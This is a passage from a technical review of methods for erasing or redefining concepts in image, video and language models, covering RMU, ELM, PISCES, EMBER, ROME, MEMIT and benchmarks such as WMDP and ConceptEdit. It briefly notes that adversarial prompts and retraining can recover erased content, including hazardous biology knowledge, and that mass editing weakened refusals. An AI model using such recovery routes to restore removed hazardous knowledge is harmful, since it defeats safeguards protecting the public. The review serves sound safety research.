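The target is the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, so the concept is that difference. Xiang and colleagues train the model towards this target with both the original prompt and an empty one, so that the erasure doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. They also train it to treat the edited twins as it did before. FID for the Van Gogh edit rose from 14.0 to 22.0 without this last part, and was 14.7 with it.

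On ordinary prompts, VisualErase, UCE and four other methods all cut the share of pictures showing explicit nudity from 35.6% to zero. VisualErase's main advantage appeared when testers tried to bring the concept back without using text (see the discussion of testing). UCE's own paper reported a 49% reduction, but that test counted exposed body parts on the full set of I2P prompts, while Xiang and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge whether a picture showed recognisable explicit nudity.

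The model sometimes covered the body with an unrequested blur, like a censor's, instead of the clothing it had learned from. Pairs of this kind would also be harder to make for violence. Clothes cover a definite part of a picture, but a threat may depend on a gun, a facial expression and the distance between two people, and an editor would have to choose which of these to change.

### Erasing a concept from a video generator

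Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, found that the same edit to a video model had different results at different layers, and that the best layer depended on the concept. An edit at the wrong layer could remove a general category and leave the specific thing.

Their method, CLEAR, works on the text encoder that reads the prompt and leaves the weights of the video model alone. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the encoder's activations into features, then compares two sets of prompts, some with the concept and some related ones without it. If a feature's average activity on the related prompts is $f_i$, and the most active feature reaches $f_{\max}$, its weight is

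$$m_i = 1 - \frac{f_i}{f_{\max}}$$

A feature that never responds to the related prompts gets a weight of 1, and one that responds three quarters as strongly as the most active feature gets 0.25. While the model runs, CLEAR multiplies the prompt's features by these weights and subtracts the result from the activations. During training, it also searches for the layer where features specific to the concept are most distinct from shared ones.

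CLEAR cut the share of video frames containing a French horn from 70.4% to 7.8% in the model Wan2.2-5B. The best earlier method reduced it to 26.8%. Xie and colleagues also examined nudity. In their plots, it separates from other content at particular layers, as parachutes do.

The weights make the result depend heavily on the related prompts. If a developer erases "riot" and the related prompts include no parades or football crowds, the features for crowds will look specific to riots. The score also suits some concepts better than others. Counting individual frames works for a French horn, but it could miss a shove, because each frame of the shove may look harmless. CLEAR changes only the encoding of the prompt, so it can do little when the video model adds violence that the prompt didn't call for.

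### The age of the models behind these results

Nearly all the figures for images come from early versions of Stable Diffusion. The ESD, CARE and VisualErase results are all for version 1.4, which dates from 2022, as are Cai and colleagues' main results. Cai and colleagues also ran smaller tests on SDXL (2023) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024), where the prototypes again made it harder to obtain the erased content with prompts designed to get round the erasure. *Beyond Text Prompts* mostly used version 1.5 and repeated the test for guns on versions 1.4 and 2.0. The video models are more recent. Xie and colleagues tested Wan2.2-5B and CogVideoX-2B, citing 2025 papers for both.

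Testing methods on the same old model makes them easier to compare, but developers can't assume that the methods will work on a current generator. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that UCE can run on any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections. MACE, which extends UCE to as many as 100 concepts, relies on the denoising schedule of diffusion models, so it can't run on generators that produce an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text. Even when a method runs on a newer model, the developer has to recheck its inputs. The prototypes for violence, for example, came from pictures that Stable Diffusion generated, and a newer model may generate quite different pictures of violence and associate the word with different things.

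## Removing knowledge of a concept from a language model

Removing a concept from a language model usually means making the model stop giving correct information about it, however the user asks. The methods differ in how they define the concept. RMU uses a collection of texts, ELM uses the model's own classification of whether a text belongs to the concept, and PISCES uses internal features whose vocabulary matches the concept. EMBER, from June 2026, also edits the vectors of individual words.

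### RMU: a concept as a collection of texts

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer system. They wanted to remove more dangerous facts than they could list, so they collected texts instead: research papers for biology, and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for computer security. Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model to turn these texts into activations that its later layers can't use.

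RMU first draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length 1 that stays the same throughout training. Write $h_{\theta}(t)$ for the original model's activations at a chosen layer when it reads token $t$, and $h_{\theta'}(t)$ for those of the edited model. Training then minimises

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{D}_f}\lVert h_{\theta'}(t) - s\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{D}_r}\lVert h_{\theta'}(t) - h_{\theta}(t)\rVert^2$$

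The first term pulls the activations of every token in the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ towards the same point, $s\,\mathbf{u}$. $s$ makes this target vector large, because Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that later layers process unusually large activations poorly. The second term keeps the activations for the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$ where they were, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes the weights of only three layers.

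RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

In effect, RMU defines the concept as whatever distinguishes the forget set from the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts about biology and computer security for the retain set, but they used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. RMU worked better when the two sets had clearly different content, which kept the model from relearning what it had lost. But with no neighbouring concepts in the retain set, the edit removed too much. The model still did well on college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU can't precisely separate what to remove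 from what to keep when Wikitext is the retain set.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, explain why the method is so blunt. If $h_1, \ldots, h_m$ are the activations for the forget set and $\bar h$ is their average, RMU's first term splits in two:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\lVert h_j - s\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar h - s\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert^2$$

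With one-dimensional activations of 2 and 6 and a target of 10, the left side is (64 + 16)/2 = 40. On the right, the average is 4, so the squared distance to the target is 36 and the spread is 4. RMU therefore moves the average and removes every difference between the activations. Suppose the forget set describes an invented person whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If all the activations reach the target, the later layers can't distinguish the two parents, and the model has to give the same answer about both.

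Shkabrii and colleagues propose a looser requirement. In their method, PINT, activations may still differ as long as they don't reveal which token comes next in the forget set. PINT measures that dependence over $m$ positions in the text as

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)$$

where $K$ records how similar the activations at each pair of positions are, $L$ records whether the next tokens are the same, and $H$ subtracts the averages. If similar activations tend to precede the same token, the value is high. Training lowers it while holding the retain set's activations in place, much as RMU does. In the example, the edited model can still give the parents different occupations, just not the right ones.

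PINT had the best average balance between forgetting and usefulness across eight settings, with models of up to seven billion parameters. Shkabrii and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much of the forget set the model can reproduce beyond guessing. But this limit covers only the exact tokens of the forget set, not paraphrases or parts of the concept that the developer forgot to include.

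*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) keeps RMU's approach but shifts only the activation dimensions that matter most for the forget set. This may preserve more related knowledge, though the choice of dimensions still depends on the forget set.

### ELM: a concept as the model itself judges it

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea behind ESD, the image method, to text. A language model can act as a classifier because the words before a text work like a label. For example, the model assigns a higher probability to a chapter from a biology textbook, and a lower one to a financial report, when they follow "Here is a text about biology". Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the same text after two different labels therefore shows which label fits better according to the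 model.

Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses one label for the concept, such as "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons", and one for the alternative, such as a novice with no knowledge of them. Write $c_-$ for the expert label and $c_+$ for the novice label. The edited model should make a text $X$ rarer the more clearly it belongs with the expert:

$$P_{\text{erased}}(X) \propto P_{\theta}(X)\left(\frac{P_{\theta}(c_+ \mid X)}{P_{\theta}(c_- \mid X)}\right)^{\eta}$$

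By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals $P_{\theta}(X \mid c_+)/P_{\theta}(X \mid c_-)$ up to a constant, and the model can compute that directly. For one token at a time, the target becomes

$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P_{\theta}(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P_{\theta}(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose a sentence about Draco Malfoy's father can continue only with "Lucius" or "John". The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with no label, 0.9 and 0.1 as an expert, and 0.3 and 0.7 as a novice. At $\eta = 1$, "Lucius" gets 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.27 and "John" gets 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4. Rescaled to add up to one, these are 0.16 and 0.84, so the edited model should usually say "John".

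ELM trains the model to match this target on the forget set and to match its own original predictions on a retain set. For smaller models, a third part of the training uses text generated from the target distribution, because these models otherwise produce gibberish when someone asks about the erased concept. The training doesn't alter the original weight matrices directly. It adds a low-rank update, the product of two thin matrices, to some of the early layers:

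$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An update of rank 4 needs only 32,768, which limits how much the edit can change.

On Zephyr-7B, ELM lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.7%, and RMU lowered it to 30.5% in the same comparison. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy was 32.2% after ELM and 46.2% after RMU. ELM's answers to questions about the erased material were also more fluent than RMU's on Zephyr-7B, though not necessarily sensible. For example, a model asked about two families of viruses replied that alphaviruses might be "alpha dominant".

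To find out whether the expert and novice labels mattered, Gandikota and colleagues replaced the target with random scores. Accuracy on biology then stayed at 57.9%, so removing that knowledge depended on the labels. On computer security, random scores lowered accuracy to 28.7%, almost as low as the 27.2% reached with the labels. Low accuracy on a concept therefore doesn't prove that the method used what the model had learned about it.

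ELM depends on the model correctly identifying what belongs to the concept. Gandikota and colleagues report that ELM damages closely related knowledge, and they expect the most difficulty with deeply interconnected concepts.

### PISCES: a concept as a set of features

RMU and ELM both train on a forget set and leave the training to find the relevant weights. PISCES, from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, finds features that stand for the concept and edits them directly. It uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of the model's MLP layers, which can also split the weight rows behind those outputs into features. The procedure is as follows:

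1. Choose words that indicate the concept. A program ranks the words in the concept's Wikipedia article by how characteristic they are, and a researcher picks two to five. For the culture of Greece, these were "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". The program then adds variants and words with similar embeddings, such as "Athenian".
2. Find features that affect those words. Multiplying a feature's vector $\mathbf{w}_f$ by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores shows which tokens the feature makes more or less likely. The program selects features with enough of the chosen words at the top or bottom of the resulting list.
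3. Check the features by hand. The researchers kept a feature whose top words included "Greek", "Greeks" and "grecque", and rejected one that mixed "Greece" with "Italians", "Americans" and "Egyptians". They also discarded any feature whose removal noticeably lowered general knowledge.
4. Measure how strongly each row $i$ of the MLP's output matrix contains each selected feature $f$. Call this $m_f^i$, and call its highest value over all rows $\hat m_f$.
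5. Reverse the feature in the rows that contain enough of it:

$$m_f^i \;\to\; -\mu\,\hat m_f \quad \text{wherever} \quad m_f^i \ge \tau\,\hat m_f$$

6. Rebuild those rows from their edited features and put them back into the model.

The threshold $\tau$ controls how many rows the edit reaches, and $\mu$ controls its strength. Suppose the highest value of a gun feature in any row is 10, with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4$. A row with 8 units of that feature and 3 of an unrelated one would change to −40 and 3, while a row with 2 units of the gun feature would stay as it was. Going well below zero makes the row push against words about guns. (The method reverses the sign where a feature or row normally works against the concept.)

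PISCES leaves most rows unchanged because rebuilding a row from its features always introduces small errors, which add up. But people can read the word lists to see what the edit removed, which is harder to work out from RMU's random direction or ELM's low-rank matrices.

### How the methods compared

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The concepts were Harry Potter, golf, baseball, guns, gambling, cannabis, pornography, uranium, ancient Rome, the Republic of Ireland and the culture of Greece. For each concept, a language model wrote simple questions with a single correct answer, and the final test used 50 of them. Another language model graded the answers. The researchers also asked similar questions about related domains, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter, to measure how much the erasure damaged other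 knowledge.

To see whether the knowledge had really gone, they retrained each edited model on text about the concept, after filtering out sentences that might answer the test questions. If the model then answered those questions correctly, it must have kept the information somewhere. The table gives each score as a percentage of the unedited model's:

| Model and method | Concept | Similar domains | General knowledge | Concept after retraining |
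|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 103.1% |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |

On Gemma, PISCES and ELM erased concepts about equally well, but ELM also removed nearly half of the related knowledge. On Llama, RMU did as well as PISCES on every measure except resistance to retraining. Retraining restored almost all of the model's accuracy on the erased concepts after RMU, and about two thirds after PISCES. So even with PISCES, much of the knowledge was still there or easy to rebuild.

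A low score after retraining can also indicate general damage to the model. Gemma edited with MEMIT, a baseline knowledge-editing method, recovered only to 52.1%, about the same as with PISCES, but it had also lost 62% of its accuracy on similar domains.

The edited models' answers suggest that PISCES often replaced a concept with a related one. When asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, the model gave "Lionel". When asked which area of a golf course contains the cup, it described the pocket of a pool table. ELM and RMU more often produced remarks about the question being a joke or a riddle. Wrong answers like "Lionel" keep the conversation fluent, but a user who doesn't know about the edit may believe them. This matters little for Harry Potter but more for cannabis, where the model gave choline, a nutrient, as the main psychoactive compound.

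### When a feature matches the concept

PISCES can erase only what the autoencoder has separated into features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore judged whether each feature they had selected in Gemma represented the concept itself. A feature for sports didn't count as a match for baseball. For uranium, they found features whose top words included "uranium" as well as "nuclear", "radioactive" and "isotope", but they judged these features to be about nuclear matters in general.

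Seven of the eleven concepts show the pattern and its exceptions:

| Concept | Features that matched | Accuracy left | Similar domains | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf | All | 3.8% | 85.3% | 76.9% |
| Baseball | All | 13.6% | 94.4% | 77.2% |
| Guns | All | 8.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% |
| Culture of Greece | All | 27.2% | 88.3% | 68.1% |
| Ancient Rome | Half | 2.7% | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| Uranium | None | 36.8% | 91.8% | 42.1% |
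| Pornography | None | 40.0% | 95.6% | 53.3% |

Across all eleven, the better the features matched, the less accuracy remained (a correlation of −0.72). This suggests that an edit works best when the model has a feature with the same boundary as the developer's definition. If the developer wants to remove uranium but the closest feature is "nuclear", they can either remove more than uranium or accept a partial erasure.

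The evidence is thin, however, because the correlation comes mainly from uranium and pornography, the only concepts with no matching feature. Among the other nine, a closer match didn't go with a more thorough erasure, and ancient Rome had the lowest score of all although only half its features matched. A match didn't make the erasure last either. After retraining, accuracy on golf and baseball mostly recovered, while accuracy on uranium recovered very little.

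The uranium edit kept 91.8% on similar domains, although an overly broad feature would also be expected to damage neighbouring concepts. The researchers tried 100 settings for each concept and chose the one that best balanced erasure against damage. The search may have produced a weak edit for uranium because a stronger one would have removed too much nuclear knowledge.

The culture of Greece shows a different problem. All its features matched, yet more than a quarter of the accuracy remained. The features may have matched the concept's name better than its content, because the words used to find them name a country, its people and its capital. Greek culture also includes theatre, food and religion, and a question can concern these without using any of the chosen words.

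### EMBER: editing the words themselves

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that erased knowledge returns so easily partly because earlier methods don't change the embeddings, the vectors that a language model first converts its tokens into. Their method, EMBER, removes the part of each embedding that relates to the concept. They intend it to be combined with a method that edits the MLP layers.

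EMBER takes 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and collects the embeddings of all the tokens in them into a matrix $E$. It then approximates the matrix as a product of two others:

$$E^{\top} \approx ZY$$

Each column $\mathbf{z}_i$ of $Z$ is a feature, and $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of that feature in token $t$. The method keeps only the largest 1% of the amounts for each feature, so that each feature is present in only a small group of tokens. It then looks for features whose average amount is at least twice as large in tokens found only in the concept's sentences as in tokens found only in the neutral ones.

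A language model checks the features that remain. It first describes what a feature's tokens have in common without being told the concept, because otherwise it might connect "wizard" with Harry Potter whether or not the feature was specific to the books. A second prompt gives it the description and the concept's name and asks whether they match. The instructions tell it to reject anything too broad, with "sport" for "basketball" as the example, and anything in which the concept is only one theme among several. Finally, EMBER subtracts the accepted features $\mathcal{F}$ from the embeddings of the concept's tokens:

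$$\mathbf{e}_t \;\to\; \mathbf{e}_t - \delta\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} Y_{i,t}\,\mathbf{z}_i$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ removes exactly the part that the features account for, though larger values often erased more. After this kind of edit and another to the MLP layers, Gemma could still talk about Prince Harry but could not name the main character in Harry Potter.

Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts: the earlier eleven plus artificial intelligence, COVID-19, Halloween, heroin, Nazism, Valentine's Day and the Second World War. They mainly used multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%. On Llama, accuracy immediately after the edit was 22.8% with RMU alone and 22.2% with EMBER added. After retraining on related text, accuracy rose to 70% with RMU alone and 47% with the combination. It rose to only 35% when EMBER was combined with the researchers' own method for the MLP layers,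 compared with 84.4% for the unedited model. Adding random noise of comparable size to the same embeddings erased much less than EMBER did, so the direction of the edit matters as well as the choice of tokens.

PISCES seems to stop a model from producing an answer more than it removes the knowledge. On eight of the concepts, it reduced accuracy on open questions to 6.5% for Gemma and 5.3% for Llama. But the models still scored 60.5% and 51.5% on multiple-choice questions, where they only had to recognise the right answer among four. Adding EMBER lowered the multiple-choice scores to 37.0% and 33.5%.

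The choice of tool also affected what a feature meant. When Suslik and colleagues applied an existing sparse autoencoder to the embeddings for Harry Potter, they found themes such as magic and witchcraft. EMBER's factorisation produced a group of names, including Hogwarts, Dumbledore and Hermione. Removing the names erases the books but not other wizards, which is presumably what a copyright holder wants, while a parent who objects to witchcraft would want the themes removed instead.

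### Concepts without a vocabulary of their own

Most of these 18 concepts have distinctive names and stable facts. Nazism and artificial intelligence are more abstract, but each has its own people, dates and technical terms. The main scores are averages, so they don't show whether these two concepts were harder to erase than golf. None of the tests covers a concept like violence, harm or cruelty.

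Such concepts would first cause trouble for EMBER, which edits only tokens that appear in the concept's sentences and not in the neutral ones. This works well for "Hogwarts", but descriptions of violence often contain ordinary words such as "hit", "strike" and "shoot", and EMBER would not edit any that also appear in the neutral sentences. Editing a word can also stop the model from handling it properly in other contexts. After EMBER erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a "romantic" film. If an edit for violence had the same effect on "wound", the model might become useless for first aid.

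With PISCES, it is hard to decide which features match the concept. A model may have separate features for shootings, beatings and threats, each narrower than violence, and a feature for crime that is broader in some ways and narrower in others. None of these exactly matches the single word "violence", but a developer could instead accept every feature that falls within the written definition. The attack definition would include features for armed robbery and strangling but exclude those for car accidents and boxing. This could mean editing many features at once, however, and in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, models tended to lose more general knowledge when more features were selected for a concept.

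The test questions would have to change as well. Questions with one correct answer work for testing knowledge of uranium, because a model either knows the atomic number or doesn't. But a model could forget every fact about violent events and still write a detailed threat, because writing a threat doesn't depend on those facts.

ELM may be easier to adapt, since its labels are ordinary sentences. Instead of describing an expert and a novice, the labels could spell out the definition of an attack and contrast a text that meets it with one that doesn't. It is not known whether a model would apply such a definition correctly, but the developer can check before training by having the unedited model score a set of labelled texts under both descriptions. The set should include an account of a robbery, a boxing report and a first-aid manual. If the boxing report scores as high as the robbery, the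 model isn't applying the condition about consent, and training on those scores would remove knowledge of both.

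## Rewriting what a concept means to a language model

Sometimes a developer wants a language model to keep a concept but understand it differently. For example, the developer might want the model to still discuss violence but apply the attack definition, under which an aimed gun is violent and a boxing match isn't. An erasure succeeds when the model stops giving correct answers about the concept, whereas an edit has to produce particular new answers wherever the concept matters. Most attempts to edit concepts reuse tools that researchers first built to edit single facts.

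### How fact editors work

A fact editor treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is located in" and Seattle. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts. The researchers ran a prompt normally, then again with noise added to the subject's embeddings, which usually made the answer wrong. They then restored activations in the noisy run to their original values, one at a time, to see which ones brought the right answer back. Much of the effect came from MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

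Their editor, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of these layers as a memory. The input is a vector called the key, which encodes the subject, and the output is a vector called the value, which encodes what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Compute the key $k_*$ by averaging the matrix's inputs at the end of "Space Needle" over texts with different random openings.
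2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" the likely answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
3. Change the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse limits how much the edit disturbs other memories. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

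ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to change thousands together. It collects the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and their values in $V_1$, then solves a least-squares problem like the one in Unified Concept Editing:

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

$\Delta$ is the change to the weights, and $C_0$ is a weighted version of the Wikipedia summary that represents existing knowledge. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had stored 96.7% of the facts, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied repeatedly.

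MEMIT still trades new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead confine the change to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. They estimate the keys to preserve, $K_0$, from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts and compute a projection $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. Whatever change $\Delta$ the editor then makes,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the preserved keys retrieve the same values as before. In practice few directions are completely unused, so the method also accepts those that existing knowledge uses very little.

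The guarantee covers only the sampled keys. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 8B, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits held, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's, but the score for neighbouring facts dropped from 89.5% to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) closely reproduced these figures in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They also found that the method's advantage was uneven on newer models, performance declined after about 5,000 edits, and editing on this scale weakened the model's refusals of unsafe requests.

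### What a concept has that a fact lacks

An editing method can store a definition like a fact, with "publisher" as the subject and the definition as the object. But a concept also has members, such as Victoria University Press, and the model may recall what the press is from its name. Anything that is a publisher can also be expected to have authors, contracts and a catalogue. Changing the stored definition doesn't directly change any of this.

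*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) measured the consequences of an edit by moving things into new categories. If a cobra becomes a dog, for instance, it should bark and play fetch. ROME made Llama-2 7B name the new category in 78% of cases, but the model chose the right answer for only 43% of the properties that should have changed, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. Simply telling the model to imagine the change gave 47%. People who received the same instruction scored 86%, so the questions were reasonable.

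### ConceptEdit

*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConceptEdit, the first benchmark for editing concepts themselves. The paper represents a concept as a pair $(c, d)$ of a name $c$ and a definition $d$. An edit replaces $d$ with a new definition $d^*$ and keeps the name. ConceptEdit has 452 concepts and 8,767 members of those concepts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, with definitions from Wikidata.

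Each new definition belongs to another concept in the set. In one version of the test, both concepts come from the same broad category, so that "military person" receives the definition of a jockey. In the other, they come from different categories, and "military person" becomes a place where people live. Wang and colleagues restored the original model after every edit and used five measures:

- **Reliability** is the share of the new definition's tokens that the model predicts correctly after "The definition of publisher is".
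- **Generalisation** repeats this with reworded prompts, such as "In simple terms, publisher is defined as".
- **Locality** is how often the model's predictions for unrelated definitions stay the same.
- **Instance change** is the fall in how often the model accepts an old member as belonging to the concept.
- **Concept consistency** uses GPT-4 to judge whether the definition that the model writes is closer to the new one, closer to the old one, or neither.

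The results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat show how far the first measure can be from the fourth. "Prompt" means placing the new definition before the question without changing any weights. The first three columns of scores are for swaps within a category:

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Instance change, same category | Instance change, different category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
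| ROME | 92.5% | 70.9% | 92.8% | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 78.5% | 89.9% | 30.8% | 35.6% |
| Prompt | 89.2% | 87.4% | 76.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Fine-tuning reproduced every token of the new definitions but changed almost no judgements about which instances belong to a concept. The instance-change scores all match whole numbers out of 452, which suggests that each concept contributed one judgement. If so, fine-tuning changed 3 answers in the same-category test and ROME changed 148.

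Even the perfect reliability score does not guarantee that the model will write the new definition correctly, because a model can predict each token correctly when given the right preceding tokens, yet drift when it generates the definition itself. GPT-4 judged 366 of the definitions written after fine-tuning to be closer to the new meaning and 71 to be closer to the old one. Fine-tuning still looked far more successful by this measure than on the membership test.

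### A recited definition of "publisher"

ConceptEdit defines a publisher as a "company that prints and distributes pressed goods or electronic media". Suppose an edit replaces this with "very tall building", which Wang and colleagues take from "skyscraper" as an example of a replacement. If the model has learned the sentence and nothing else, its answers might look like this:

| Question | Answer that fits the new definition | Answer from a model that only recites it |
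|---|---|---|
| What is the definition of "publisher"? | A very tall building | A very tall building |
| Is Victoria University Press a publisher? | No | Yes |
| Is the Empire State Building a publisher? | Yes | No |
| Does a publisher have many floors? | Yes | Not necessarily |

ROME's formula suggests one reason for the gap. In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix and "publisher" has the key $(1, 0)$. If Victoria University Press has the key $(0.1, 1)$, its value moves only a tenth as much as the value for "publisher". The membership question contains the word "publisher", so the edited memory still has some effect. But ROME chooses the new value to make the model continue a definition, not to make it answer "no" about the press. ROME also penalizes changes in how the model continues "publisher is a", which may work against an edit meant to change what a publisher is.

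Wang and colleagues also repeated the noise-and-restore experiment for "publisher". Recalling a member's category depended strongly on early MLP layers, whereas connecting the member with the concept depended more on attention in the first ten layers. ROME and MEMIT edit only MLP weights, which might explain why they change definitions more easily than membership. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation for rules, with formulas and descriptions concentrated in earlier layers and worked instances in middle ones. Its method therefore updates the two groups separately, which improved rule editing, but the paper doesn't test redefined concepts.

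The membership test also has faults. Its prompt begins with two solved examples, one of which places FrancoAngeli, an Italian publishing house, in the category "publisher". When "publisher" is the concept being edited, the prompt therefore gives the edited model an example of the old meaning. DBpedia's member lists also contain errors, such as an infantry regiment and a civil war under "military person", although a filter removes members that the unedited model doesn't recognise.

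### Losing old members and gaining new ones

An edited model may reject Victoria University Press because it has learned the new meaning, or only because the edit damaged the old one. *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds tests of whether the model accepts the new definition's members as examples of the edited concept and places the concept under the new definition's parent category. The scores below are for LLaMA-2-7B, with replacement definitions drawn from a different category. MICE, the paper's own method, keeps the new definitions in an external memory and inserts the relevant ones into the prompt.

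| Method | Reliability | Old members rejected | New members accepted | New parent accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 43.3% | 14.6% | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| ROME | 99.6% | 43.8% | 12.0% | 49.3% |
| MEMIT | 97.7% | 40.5% | 20.4% | 51.8% |
| Prompt | 88.9% | 6.2% | 30.3% | 79.4% |
| MICE | 91.4% | 13.4% | 36.1% | 75.3% |

ROME made the model reject over two fifths of the old members but accept fewer than one eighth of the new ones. Prompting added more new members but removed almost none of the old ones. The fine-tuning scores differ greatly from ConceptEdit's, probably because the two studies used different versions of fine-tuning, so the earlier "100% and under 1%" shouldn't be generalized to all fine-tuning.

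Interpreting an edit requires both membership columns. After MEMIT edited the older GPT-2 XL, the model accepted 94% of new members but rejected only 3% of old ones. A model that tended to answer "yes" would get similar scores without understanding any definition.

Niu and colleagues also tried adding a few edits about members to each MEMIT edit. This improved both membership scores but slightly worsened judgements about whether two concepts share a parent. Editing many concepts in succession is even harder. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports that after 100 edits, ROME's performance on ConceptEdit was already very low, while its edits of ordinary facts still worked fairly well.

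However, a model shouldn't always reject a concept's old members. Niu and colleagues introduce their benchmark with the example of redefining "gender" to include non-binary people. Male and female remain genders under the new definition, but a model that still classifies them as genders would fail under the formula for instance change. The measure suits swapped definitions, where the old members should usually go, but evaluating a realistic revision requires a list of which members leave, stay and join.

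### Whether a definition is what a model uses

ConceptEdit assumes that a definition governs membership, as a rule would. Psychologists have long doubted that ordinary concepts work this way. In prototype theory, which Eleanor Rosch's research in the 1970s did much to establish, people represent a category by a summary of its typical features. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin because it shares more of them. Exemplar theory dispenses with the summary. People remember individual members and classify a new thing by its total similarity to them:

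$$\text{support for category } A = \sum_{j \in A} s(x, e_j)$$

where $x$ is the new thing, $e_j$ is a remembered member and $s$ measures their similarity. If a small press resembles three remembered publishers at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, "publisher" gets a total of 2.1. Three skyscrapers at 0.1 each give "skyscraper" only 0.3. Learning the sentence "a publisher is a very tall building" changes none of these numbers. On the exemplar account, a person could recite the sentence and still classify every press as before. In ConceptEdit, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat came close to this after fine-tuning, although ROME and MEMIT changed about a third of its judgements about members.

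Language models seem to rely partly on similarity when they pass a category's properties on to its members. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) found that models' judgements correlated strongly with how similar the nouns for the category and its member were, and that similarity explained many of their mistakes. But the internal directions responsible for these judgements also reflected the taxonomy. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) sets up a purer case by training models on invented entities and their properties without ever naming a category. In this design, a label such as "is an animal" would be just one more shared property, and there would be no definition for an editor to rewrite.

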